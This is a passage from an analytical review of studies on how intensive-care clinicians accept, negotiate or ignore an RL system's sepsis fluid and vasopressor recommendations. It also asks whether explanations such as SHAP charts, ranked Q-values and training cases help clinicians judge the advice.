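Clinicians in the **ignore** group usually read the advice and criticised it but kept their own plan. One attending with more than ten years in intensive care rejected both the vasopressor and the fluid advice for the 39-year-old woman. The attending thought her high blood sugar was probably making her lose fluid in her urine, so she needed more than 75 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. Another attending said a recommendation had made them think harder about vasopressors, but it did not change their decision.

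One advanced practice provider negotiated a plan that was partly the system's and partly their own. They first accepted a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then looked through the record again, noticed that the patient had not had any fluid, and decided to give a little fluid too.

Clinicians in the **Consider** group either accepted a recommendation whole or rejected it, depending on how sure they were. One attending was ambivalent about a patient whose blood pressure was slightly low but whose heart rate was improving, and deferred to the AI. For another patient, the same attending dismissed a recommendation of 0.25 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline almost immediately after reading it.

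Some clinicians **rely** on the recommendation, a pattern that Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues also call "trust". One attending looked at the chart of ranked treatments, asked whether a higher score meant that patients had done better, and concluded that they would have to go with it. But the score was the system's estimate of each treatment's value, not a record of how patients had fared.

In 45 of the 72 decisions, the researchers heard no sign that the AI had influenced the clinician. About 30 decisions matched the AI's recommendation, but the clinician fully changed course to follow it in only 12, so most of the matches were not acceptances. These counts depend on what clinicians said aloud, and a clinician can be influenced by a suggestion without mentioning it.

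Three decisions per clinician are too few to show whether the four named patterns are habits. Suppose the advice had the same chance of influencing every clinician on every decision, 27 in 72 or 37.5%. By luck alone, about six of the 24 clinicians would then show no influence in any of their three decisions (24 × 0.625³ = 5.9), and about one would show some influence in all three (24 × 0.375³ = 1.3). The actual numbers were seven and two. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues also cite three clinicians in their accounts of both ignoring and negotiating. The four patterns describe well what clinicians did in particular decisions, but they are much weaker evidence that clinicians differ in how they usually respond.

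The groups don't divide by seniority either. Five of the seven clinicians who ignored the advice were attendings, as were both of those who relied on it. The negotiators rated the recommendations more useful than everyone else did, at 4.6 against 2.8 on a seven-point scale. That could mean that examining advice part by part makes it more useful, or that clinicians only examine it this way if they already think it has value.

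### Splitting the advice by drug, dose and timing

Most often, clinicians who negotiated accepted the recommendation for one drug and rejected it for the other, but how often they did so is unclear. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues report in their text that this happened in 14 of the group's 36 decisions, but their chart appears to show nine, six for fluid and three for vasopressors. If the other counts are right, 14 is too high, because the 18 decisions that the advice didn't influence and the 6 full acceptances leave only 12. Perhaps the 14 includes decisions in which a clinician agreed about one drug without being influenced by the advice.

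The text and chart also disagree about dose. According to the text, clinicians engaged with the recommended amount in 12 decisions and mostly rejected it, but the chart appears to show only six decisions, with the clinician accepting the amount in four. Clinicians clearly accepted the amount in some cases and rejected it in others. One attending, who already agreed that a patient needed fluid, was happy to let the system choose how much because that was "one less decision" to make. Another refused to hold back fluid from the 39-year-old woman just because her kidneys were failing.

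Some clinicians accepted the recommended treatment but wanted to change its timing. One attending thought a recommended vasopressor was reasonable but wanted to give fluid first and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the fluid didn't work. Another clinician saw a recommendation for a vasopressor and instead delayed the fluid they had planned.

The attending who wanted to try fluid first may not have been disagreeing with the AI Clinician. The system records treatment in each four-hour block as the total amount of fluid and the maximum vasopressor dose, so a doctor who gives fluid at noon and starts a vasopressor at two o'clock looks the same in the data as one who starts both at noon. A recommendation for "more fluid, more vasopressor" could therefore have come largely from patients whose doctors tried fluid first. But a clinician who sees the two doses side by side would naturally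 take them as an instruction to start both now.

Negotiators also weighed the severity or urgency of the case in 12 of the 36 decisions. They were more willing to accept advice they disagreed with when the patient looked stable. One fellow who would have tried fluid was comfortable giving a vasopressor instead because the choice was "a coin toss anyway". If other doctors behave like this, recommendations will change treatment mainly where doctors think the choice matters least.

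A later experiment by the same group had similar results, though it did not use an RL system. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues had 25 fellows think aloud about four complicated sepsis patients, with several kinds of AI display. All six fellows who saw a direct recommendation to wean one patient off his second vasopressor accepted it, but most of those who saw other displays reached the same conclusion. Fellows rarely accepted information that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after it led them to think again and find their own reason to agree. When a recommendation was more aggressive than they liked, such as adding a second vasopressor, they often made it conditional on the patient's response to fluid.

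Advice can still affect a decision by bringing an option to the doctor's attention. For one patient, every version of the AI display mentioned diuretics, which make the body shed fluid. Twelve of the 19 fellows who saw a display considered diuretics, and nine of those twelve gave them. Only one of the six fellows without a display considered them. The comparison group is small, and a Fisher exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference isn't conclusive. But it fits the recordings, in which fellows said they might not have thought of diuretics otherwise.

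Whether clinicians want advice also depends on the type of decision. The fellows and the care teams that Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues observed saw little use for AI in steps already set by protocol, such as starting fluid and antibiotics at the first suspicion of sepsis, and more use where practice varies. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that five clinicians discussing a sepsis case were similarly sceptical about advice on the first fluids, but more open to advice on later fluids and the choice of vasopressor if they could trust the data behind it. Neither group was judging an RL system, but the AI Clinician mostly advises on the part of treatment where they wanted help.

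### Objections that expose a fault in the system

Doctors gave many reasons for overriding the AI, some better than others. One useful test is whether a reason would apply equally to a good recommendation. "This patient's lungs are filling with fluid" is a good reason to reject more fluid because it is specific to that recommendation. "I don't do it that way" is weaker because it applies to any unfamiliar recommendation, including good ones.

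The problem with the recommended fluid doses is easy to verify. The third of the retrained system's five fluid levels is 75 ml over four hours, or about 19 ml an hour. An attending physician compared this dose to "sprinkling water on her". The clinicians were used to the guideline's starting amount of around 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, or 2,100 ml for a 70 kg patient.

The 75 ml dose comes from how the system groups past treatment into fluid levels, not from a judgment that 75 ml is a sensible treatment. The levels divide up all the amounts that patients received in four-hour blocks, and most of those amounts were small. Some were probably never meant to treat low blood pressure. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, point out that 30 ml in four hours suggests an infusion that only keeps a drip line open. A clinician who dismisses 75 ml has therefore found a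 real defect in how the system represents treatment, but this doesn't show that the system is wrong about whether the patient needs more fluid.

The four-hour interval is another design fault, and the AI Clinician's developers had already conceded that it was coarse. Clinicians found it suitable for following trends and for stable patients, but four said they would not commit to a riskier treatment for that long. One attending said that when in doubt, doctors normally give some fluid and check after an hour or two whether it has helped. A clinician told Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". A recommendation that fixes both drugs for four hours does not let clinicians use a small dose as a test.

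The most common objection was that the system lacks information doctors get at the bedside. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want a further examination, such as scanning the heart with ultrasound or raising the patient's legs, which sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether extra fluid would help. Three mentioned how ill the patient looks. One attending said that if the AI's fluid recommendation differed from their own judgement, they would do these tests and decide on the amount from the results.

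That would be a good response to advice, because the disagreement would lead to a test that decides the dose. But during the study the clinicians, like the system, couldn't examine anyone. They had roughly the same data as the system, and the background notes were designed to add nothing that could guide treatment. The missing bedside information was therefore as much a reason to be unsure of their own dose as of the AI's.

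### What the patients' records showed

Patients' written notes contain some of the information that the system lacks. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the original AI Clinician and looked for its most surprising output, hypothesizing that surprises would often be faults. They chose one patient for whom the policy recommended far more treatment than doctors usually gave, and another for whom it predicted a much better outcome than the patient actually had. They used the system's own model to simulate five possible courses for each patient under the policy, then compared these with the full medical record.

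The patient with the aggressive recommendation had just had heart bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay in intensive care, she was recovering well, and her doctors had greatly reduced or stopped her fluid and vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 ml of fluid over four hours and 0.13 mcg/kg/min of vasopressor. An earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, which this treatment would probably have made worse. The system's variables did not include the operation. Any doctor on the ward would have known about it and would have been right to override the recommendation.

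The recommendation also rested on very little evidence. In the training data, doctors had given this combination to six patients in the same state, and all six had survived. They had given the most common treatment, about 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor, to 161 patients, of whom 13 died. An algorithm that ignores sample size ranks the rare treatment higher. Yet if every patient had a 92% chance of surviving with either treatment, all six would survive about 60% of the time.

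Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they looked at the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommended action least often. On average, the training data contained 6.4 examples of that action per state, against 154.5 of the most common one. In 99 of the 100 states, doctors' usual choice was no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. These states covered about a quarter of the training data. A doctor therefore has good reason to be suspicious when the AI Clinician unexpectedly suggests a vasopressor, even if they don't know how few examples support it.

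The other patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. He was alive after 90 days in all five simulated courses. In reality, he, his family and his doctors eventually decided against further aggressive treatment, and he died soon afterwards. The system's variables did not include the cancer, which fluid and vasopressors could not have cured. A system that maximises survival also cannot account for a change in the patient's goal to comfort.

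The simulations had another fault that a clinician would notice at once. Among simulated patients who left intensive care and survived, 52.8% left while on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the real records. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before they leave intensive care. Ji and colleagues suspect two causes. A brief dose early in a four-hour block counts for the whole block, and the developers cut records off after 20 blocks, so patients still in intensive care at that point appear to have left.

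Ji and colleagues chose both patients because they were extreme, so we can't estimate from their review what share of surprising recommendations are wrong. The review does show that a clinician with the notes can sometimes find out why a recommendation is surprising. This is much harder for a doctor who sees only two doses on a screen.

### Objections to anything unfamiliar

Eight of the clinicians in Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues' study expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluid before vasopressors. An advanced practice provider rejected starting a vasopressor, despite the AI's high score for it, because "we never jump straight to vasopressors".

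This objection is hard to classify. Some studies suggest that earlier vasopressors could benefit patients. But guidelines draw on randomised trials, while the AI Clinician's policy comes entirely from past records, so a doctor has reason to demand stronger evidence for a recommendation that contradicts the guidelines. The conflict will come up often. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, doctors left out vasopressors about 85% of the time. They gave neither drug about 25% of the time, which was more often than any of the learned policies recommended.

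The objection is stronger when it refers to the patient's condition. One attending asked why the system would recommend a vasopressor for someone whose blood pressure wasn't low, and said they were rapidly losing faith in it. Ji and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in the bypass patient, who also had no clear need for blood pressure support.

Appeals to personal practice are much weaker. Five clinicians, most of them experienced, judged the AI against their own habits. One didn't find a recommendation useful if it started out far from what they would personally do. Some assumed that the system reflected the average of doctors less skilled than themselves, so they also felt free to dismiss advice that matched common practice. They misunderstood the AI Clinician, which picks the treatment with the highest estimated value, not the most popular one. Their reasoning also makes a doctor's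 own view impossible to challenge, because the doctor can dismiss advice as wrong if it differs from that view and as mediocre if it matches what everyone else does.

In interviews about the original AI Clinician, staff at three London hospitals raised both specific and general objections. *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) reports two sets of interviews, with only one person taking part in both. In the first, staff described how their hospitals treat sepsis. In the second, staff worked through the case of a real patient, a 45-year-old woman, at four, seven and ten hours. The paper lists nine participants in its abstract but eight (five clinicians and three nurses) in its methods.

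At seven and ten hours, the system recommended about twice the fluid the patient had received and between a quarter and about a third of the vasopressor. By then her blood pressure was well above the usual target. A junior nurse worried that more fluid would overload the patient, who was passing little urine. Another nurse would have reduced the fluid once the blood pressure reached its target. A senior nurse was willing to start treatment on the AI's advice, but couldn't see why it still recommended a small dose of vasopressor after the target had been met.

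These objections are specific enough to check against the patient's chart. But the senior nurse's objection applies even more to the doctors who treated the patient, because they had kept her on roughly three to four times the dose the AI recommended. In the interviews, staff had to justify following the AI but not following the doctors.

Micocci and colleagues cite only one doctor individually from this exercise, who was in their first year after medical school. On a night shift, this doctor would follow the AI only if it agreed with their own view and seemed sensible, and otherwise would rather ask a colleague. Asking is reasonable, because a more experienced colleague can examine the patient and explain their reasoning. But a doctor who follows only advice they already agree with will never change a plan because of it. At most, the system can add some confidence or fill in a detail, as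 it did for the attending who let it choose the amount of fluid.

The reason for an override matters to anyone who wants to learn from it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) contrasts two ways of reading overrides. According to the paper, work on RL for treatment treats the system as the teacher, so a departure from its policy is evidence of a clinician's mistake. The paper proposes treating the clinician as the teacher instead, and adjusting the system until its recommendations reflect the judgement behind earlier overrides. That would be valuable when a doctor overrode a recommendation because the patient had recently had heart surgery. But if the doctor never starts with vasopressors, learning from the override would train the system to agree with that doctor, and it could lose whatever it had found that doctors had missed. A record of the final dose alone can't distinguish these cases,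 so the system would also have to collect the reason.

### Trial evidence and willingness to use the system

Several clinicians objected to the whole system because nobody had shown that it helps patients. This objection doesn't help a doctor tell a good recommendation from a bad one, but it is a fair reason to give all of them less weight. Zhao argues that RL systems should need stronger evidence the more immediate and irreversible their actions are, and a vasopressor acts within minutes.

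The clinicians disagreed about what would count as evidence. Two attendings wanted a randomised trial. Two others would have accepted a study of whether patients did better when doctors followed the advice. Such a study has the same weakness as the original evidence for the AI Clinician, because doctors may follow the advice more readily in patients who are less sick. Another attending proposed ignoring patient outcomes and testing how often the system matched the attending's own decisions. If they agreed 95% of the time, the attending would let the system run by itself and get some sleep. That would save work, but a system built to copy a doctor can't improve on that doctor's treatment.

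After the on-screen experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked their 86 ICU doctors similar questions, using scales from 1 to 5. The doctors rated randomised trial evidence slightly more important than observational evidence (averages of 3.33 and 3.01, p = 0.011), though neither score was far above the midpoint. Doctors in training and consultants both leaned against using an AI system for sepsis prescriptions, rating their likelihood of doing so at 2.55 and 2.16 on average. The difference between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.091).

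Yet these same doctors had changed their prescriptions when the AI's doses appeared on the screen, so a recommendation can influence even doctors who say they are reluctant to use it. Doctors who say they trust the system may still not follow it fully. The clinicians who thought aloud agreed that even good evidence about the system as a whole would not replace their judgement on individual patients. A successful trial might persuade more doctors to look at the recommendations, but many would probably still follow the advice on one drug and not the other.

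## Do explanations help doctors judge a recommendation?

Some of the clinicians who thought aloud tried to guess where a recommendation had come from. An explanation could tell them, and Nagendran and colleagues note that clinicians, AI researchers and regulators all ask for explanations. People also hope that explanations will protect patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual reasoning, which is that a doctor who gets a bad recommendation with an explanation will notice that the explanation is faulty or doesn't fit the patient, and will reject the dose.

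An explanation can only help doctors judge a recommended dose if explanations for bad doses look different from explanations for good ones. Most of the explanations researchers have tried on ICU doctors don't meet that condition.

### What each explanation shows

| Explanation | What the doctor sees | Question it can answer | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the group's centre | Five measurements that are nearest to the average for the patient's state | In what ways is this patient typical of the group? | 86 doctors, on screen |
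| SHAP feature chart | Five measurements that did most to place the patient in the state | Why this group and not another? | 24 clinicians, thinking aloud |
| Ranked treatments | Five treatments in order of Q-value, coloured by how often doctors gave them | What else could I do, and how unusual is it? | 24 clinicians, thinking aloud |
| Q-value difference | A sentence on how far the recommended dose outscores the alternatives | Is this a close call? | 19 doctors, mock ward |
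| Predicted mortality | The expected change in short-term risk of death after a change of dose | How much is there to gain? | 19 doctors, mock ward |
| Influential training cases | Three past cases that did most to shape the system's estimates | Which patients does this rest on? | 19 doctors, mock ward |

The 19 doctors in the mock ward also saw a list of the five most important features.

The closeness explanation uses the distance by which the AI Clinician matches a patient to a state. This distance adds up the gaps between the patient's values and the state's averages:

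$$d^2=\sum_j (x_j-c_j)^2$$

Here $x_j$ is the patient's value for variable *j* and $c_j$ is the state's average, both on a standard scale. Nagendran and colleagues ranked the variables by the gap between $x_j$ and $c_j$ and showed doctors the five with the smallest gaps. They reasoned that a recommendation applies best to a patient who is typical of the state.

But a variable with a small gap may not matter much. If the patient's temperature is normal, and most states have a normal average temperature, temperature could top the list even though it did not help distinguish this state from the others. The list also leaves out the variables on which the patient differs most from the group. A doctor deciding whether the group's dose suits this patient would probably want to see those first.

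Sivaraman and colleagues used a method that does pick out what separates one state from the rest. For each of the 750 states, they trained a second model to predict whether a patient belonged to it. They then applied Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP), which divides a model's prediction among the variables that went into it. The idea comes from game theory, where it is a way to share winnings among players who contributed unequally. A variable's share is the average change in the prediction from adding that variable, over every order in which one could add them:

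$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

*F* is the full set of variables, *S* is a subset without variable *i*, and *f* is the model's prediction from a given subset. Suppose a model uses only blood pressure and lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation. With neither value, it gives a patient a 1% chance of belonging to a state. The chance is 5% with blood pressure alone, 3% with lactate alone, and 15% with both. Blood pressure adds 4 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 8 points. Lactate adds 2 or 10, so its share is 6. The shares add up to the full rise of 14 points.

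Other explanation methods would have produced different reasons for the same recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues tried several and chose this one because its charts were simpler and made more clinical sense. That is a reasonable way to design a display, but it means the charts will tend to look sensible even when the recommended dose is not.

### Why the group doesn't justify the dose

Closeness and SHAP both explain why the system put a patient in a particular state, but not why a dose is the best one for that state. The system forms its states from patients' measurements, before it works out which treatments led to survival. If the developers reversed the reward, so that the system recommended the dose it expected to kill the most patients, every patient would still be in the same state and both explanations would be unchanged.

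The clinicians who saw the SHAP chart read it as a justification of the dose. One asked why low blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function and hydration, would lead to starting fluids and not vasopressors. The clinician could not find an answer and went against the AI's recommendation. The chart showed only that low urea nitrogen had helped group the patient into her state. Another clinician had assumed that a recommendation was based on the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and spent extra effort trying to understand why the chart listed urea nitrogen instead. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that explaining only how patients were grouped limited how useful the charts could be.

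The ranked chart concerns the dose, and a doctor can use it to see whether the top treatment scores only slightly higher than the next one and whether almost nobody gives it. The gap between the two treatments can also be stated in a sentence, as a difference in Q-values. On the AI Clinician's scale, ignoring the discount, Q-values of 80 and 78 correspond to estimated survival chances of 90% and 89%. A doctor with any specific reason to prefer the second treatment could reasonably choose it.

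Predicted mortality expresses the benefit in terms doctors already use, but it comes from the same past records as the recommendation. If vasopressors look good in those records because healthier patients got them, the system will recommend too much vasopressor and also predict too large a fall in mortality. The prediction then looks like independent evidence for the recommendation, even though both reflect the same bias in the records.

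Showing doctors the patients in the training data who most influenced a recommendation could expose this kind of error. The aggressive recommendation for the woman recovering from bypass surgery was based on only six past patients. A doctor who could look at three of them might see that they had little in common with her.

### Effects on what doctors prescribed

In the on-screen experiment, the average dose shifts were almost the same with and without the explanation. But the 5 ml/h difference in fluid has a margin of error of about 41 ml/h either way, based on the spread that Nagendran and colleagues report over 24 cases and if we treat the arms as independent. The explanation could therefore have had a moderate effect in either direction that the experiment did not detect.

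The average dose shift also doesn't measure whether explanations help doctors judge a recommendation. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and those two effects could cancel out in the average. Nobody knows which of the AI Clinician's doses in those 24 cases were good, so the experiment could test whether the explanation persuaded doctors, but not whether it helped them judge the advice.

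The study by Sivaraman and colleagues had the same problem. Clinicians agreed with the AI about equally often in every format, but each format had only 24 decisions, so any difference between two formats smaller than about 28 percentage points could have been due to chance.

The recordings show that explanations sometimes changed decisions. One attending wanted to restart a vasopressor, saw from the ranked chart that very few doctors had done so for similar patients, and gave fluid instead. This moved the attending towards the AI, while the question about urea nitrogen moved another clinician away from it, so the two changes cancel in an average. The attending seems to have responded largely to what other doctors had done, which a hospital could display without an RL system.

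### Effects on what doctors thought

Explanations had clearer effects on clinicians' opinions of the AI. The clinicians in the think-aloud study rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when they saw the SHAP chart than when they saw only text (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positively (0.51 to 1.66). They did not rate the ranked chart significantly higher than plain text on either question.

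The 1.08 comes from a question about how the AI had affected clinicians' confidence, and they credited it with making them more confident. But when Sivaraman and colleagues asked how confident clinicians were in their own decisions, the answers did not differ significantly between formats.

Clinicians also rated the cases 1.08 points more difficult with the ranked chart than with no AI. Sivaraman and colleagues think the chart showed some clinicians a reasonable treatment they had overlooked and wasted the time of others who were never going to change their plan. The first group may have been right to find the cases harder. But the fixed order of the formats could also explain part of the rise in both the difficulty and the usefulness ratings.

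The 86 doctors in the on-screen experiment found the closeness explanation less useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, doctors in training rated its usefulness 2.22 on average and consultants rated it 1.97. Doctors who rated it higher did not prescribe doses closer to the AI's. Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that self-reports are a good way to evaluate explanations.

That conclusion goes a little further than the result. If an explanation shows a doctor that the system's assessment of the patient is wrong, the doctor may reject the dose and rate the explanation as very useful. A measure of closeness to the AI's dose would count this as a failure. Since some useful explanations should lead to acceptance and others to rejection, we wouldn't expect a simple correlation between usefulness and adherence. The result does show that we can infer very little from a high rating about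 what the doctor prescribed.

### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

The eye-tracking study recorded what doctors looked at instead of relying on what they said. Each doctor wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two pointed at the eyes. The study covered the 19 doctors in the mock ward whose recordings were usable. They were fairly junior, averaging 3.6 years in intensive care.

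After the doctor's first prescription, a large television by the bed displayed the AI's doses, with an explanation in each corner. The researchers had made up both the doses and the explanations. They changed the explanations' positions between patients so that none benefited from always being at the top left. Each doctor saw six patients, four with safe recommended doses and two with unsafe ones.

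Nagendran and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye stops scanning and rests on one place:

| Average fixations (95% confidence interval) | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI screen as a whole | 704 (593–814) | 962 (861–1063) | 37% |
| Explanations | 75 (59–90) | 94 (77–111) | 25% |

The increase in attention to the whole screen is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the increase for the explanations could be. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommended doses and find no sign that the explanations helped the doctors.

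Their data can't rule it out, however, and their own calculation after the study suggested that the sample was too small to detect a difference. Based on the published intervals, the change in fixations on explanations could be anything from a fall of about 4 to a rise of about 42. A rise of 28, well within that range, would match the 37% increase for the whole screen. So doctors' attention to the explanations may have grown in proportion to their attention to the whole screen, or not at all.

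Even a much larger eye-tracking study would not show what the doctors were thinking. A doctor might look at a dose for a long time because it is persuasive, shocking or printed in small text. Doctors looked at the influential training cases about 6.1 times as much as would be expected by chance from their area on the screen, the highest ratio of the four explanations. The ratio for the feature chart was 3.3. Yet the doctors rated the training cases by far the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general. The training cases were mostly text and the feature chart was mostly graphics, so the extra gaze may just be reading time. Fixations did not correlate with rated usefulness for any of the four explanations.

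The doctors may have concentrated less on the AI than on their ordinary sources of information. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and the doctors blinked 23.7 times a minute while looking at the AI's doses and explanations, compared with 12.0 while looking at the patient, the monitor and the paper chart. But neither blink rate nor the number of fixations was clearly related to how far a doctor moved towards the AI's dose.

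For each patient, doctors saw the same four explanations whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous. If the explanation for a sensible dose included an encouraging difference in Q-values, the same difference appeared next to a gross overdose. A careful reader might notice that the explanation didn't match the dose, but would find no fault in the reasoning that wasn't also there when the advice was good. Every recommendation also came with explanations, so the study can't show whether they made doctors more or less likely to reject a dangerous dose, and recruiting more doctors would not fix this. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that quality of explanation should have been a separate condition. They suggest a design with six arms, in which doctors get safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none.

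### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) compared explained and unexplained advice on treating depression. The researchers asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a trained system, and made them right two thirds of the time by the specialists' standard. They told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that clinicians would not form an opinion of one model's reliability.

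Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with it. Some of the advice came with no explanation, and the rest came with one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was a line stating only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. The feature explanation listed four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. The third kind listed relevant prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

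Without advice, clinicians scored 0.357 on average. With advice, they scored as follows:

| Explanation | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Overall, clinicians did not make significantly better choices with correct advice than with no advice, but they made significantly worse choices with wrong advice. When Jacobs and colleagues analyzed each kind of explanation separately, clinicians scored significantly lower than they did unaided only when wrong advice came with a feature explanation (0.262 against 0.357, p = 0.004).

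The experiment shows that feature explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice, but it doesn't establish that they made bad advice more dangerous. Wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, and adding a feature explanation changed the score by 0.036. The margin of error was roughly 0.07, so that difference could easily be chance. The explanations may have failed to protect clinicians because the listed features were true facts about the patient, and a true fact next to a bad recommendation can make it look well founded.

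Prescribing rules had the best score of the four, 0.327, when the advice was wrong. A rule connects the patient to the drug, so a clinician can read that insomnia favours a sedating drug and see that the recommended drug isn't one. But 0.327 is within the margin of error of 0.298, so the result is only a reason to test such explanations again.

The placebo, a meaningless explanation, also tests whether people are reassured simply by being given one. When Shafti and colleagues had members of the public predict pupils' grades, explanations increased the AI's influence, but poor explanations increased it as much as good ones. Clinicians choosing antidepressants showed no such effect. When the advice was wrong, they did about as well with a meaningless explanation as with none.

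Clinicians' opinions of the advice again differed from their behaviour. They rated wrong advice slightly less helpful than right advice (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), so some of them noticed a problem, but the wrong advice still lowered their scores. The type of explanation didn't significantly affect how helpful they found the advice. Clinicians who said they knew machine learning best rated the recommendations as more useful, yet those who called themselves "extremely familiar" with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all.

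That 5% is oddly close to the 4% or so expected if someone picked one of the 24 drugs at random. The researchers recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant $20, so some people may have clicked through without reading. If so, the true effects of both advice and explanations would be larger than the published ones. *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019) appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment rather than a second one. It reports the same harm from wrong advice with the drugs scored on a four-point scale, so the result doesn't depend on the scoring.

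### Explanations that doctors have to open

Busy doctors may not want to study an explanation for every recommendation. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) discussed tools that give advice on antidepressant treatment with primary care clinicians, whose visits in the United States average about 20 minutes. The clinicians did not want to decide whether to trust the tool every time they used it. Jacobs and colleagues recommend explanations that open on request and show how the advice differs from the standard of care.

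An experiment with British prescribers gives some idea of how often doctors would open explanations. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals whether each of 12 patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. For some patients, the clinicians also received advice from an AI system that did not use RL. They opened the system's explanations in 9% of the cases where they could.

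If each clinician had AI advice in half of the cases, 9% is about 23 cases in total. Just over half of the clinicians opened an explanation at least once, so most of those who did cannot have opened a second. One reason may be that an explanation took about a quarter of the time a clinician spent on the case.

Clinicians managed fairly well without explanations. Most of their decisions were similar with and without the AI, and they could identify and ignore its incorrect advice. When the AI had an effect, it made them more cautious about switching to tablets, though half of the clinicians disagreed that it had changed their decisions. *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support* concludes that explanations are likely to have a minor role at the point of care. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), a summary from the research network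 behind the study, interprets the 9% as a sign that clinicians put speed, clarity and trust ahead of technical detail.

The 9% has other possible interpretations. Doctors don't need an explanation when they agree with the advice, so they should leave an optional one unopened most of the time. Explanations would still be useful if doctors opened them mainly when something looked wrong, but an average over all cases can't show whether they did. Clinicians also had a national checklist for deciding when to switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, so they could check the advice directly. ICU doctors have no checklist that gives the right dose of noradrenaline, so they may have more use for an explanation.

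### Were the explanations too weak?

Nagendran and colleagues offer several reasons why their explanation might have added nothing. One is a ceiling effect, meaning the recommendation alone may have already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. This seems unlikely as a general account, because doctors who saw the AI's doses still prescribed quite different amounts, leaving plenty of room for an explanation to persuade them. But the doctors who remained unconvinced might not have followed the AI under any circumstances.

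Alternatively, doctors making a series of decisions may have settled early into a habit of using or skipping the explanation. They spent only about four seconds longer on cases with an explanation, so they can't have studied it for long unless they saved time elsewhere.

The strongest defence of explanations is that this one was poor. Nagendran and colleagues place it at the basic end of what counts as an explanation. Several doctors commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense, as might be expected from a list that shows whichever variables are near the group's average. The negative result is therefore good evidence against this kind of list but weak evidence against explanations that compare treatments.

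RL systems are attractive because they might find patterns that doctors have missed. But if doctors accept only explanations that match what they know about physiology, they will reject the system's reasons when it has found something new. Explanations designed to satisfy them would therefore be most convincing for recommendations that add little to what they already know.

Explanations seem to help more when the doctor can check them. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues, in which explanations improved the accuracy of doctors who did not specialize in reading X-rays. An explanation can mark a shadow on an X-ray for the doctor to look at, but a doctor can't check a Q-value against anything at the bedside. The doctor can still check whether past patients resembled this one, whether enough of them got the recommended treatment, and whether the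 system has information about a recent operation.

### Making the policy itself easier to read

According to Sivaraman and colleagues, explanation methods designed for RL need either a different way of training that produces a human-readable policy, or an accurate model of how patients would have responded to other treatments. The researchers wanted to keep the well-known AI Clinician, so they applied standard explanation methods to its grouping of patients.

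Developers can make a policy more readable by limiting its advice to decision points where the records support a choice. For each group of similar patients, they count how often doctors gave each treatment. If nearly all doctors chose the same treatment, the records contain little evidence about the alternatives, so the system gives no advice. If doctors were split between two or more treatments, with enough patients on each, the system shows how the outcomes compare.

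A minimum of 20 past patients per treatment, for example, would have excluded the recommendation for the bypass patient, which met the AI Clinician's own cut-off of about five. A doctor using a system with such a minimum would know that a fair number of colleagues had given each treatment it suggested.

The drawback is that the system would give conventional advice, or none, in unusual situations. Many of the AI Clinician's unusual recommendations would disappear, including any that were right. A large number of patients also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because doctors may have chosen different treatments for patients who looked sicker in ways that the record doesn't capture.

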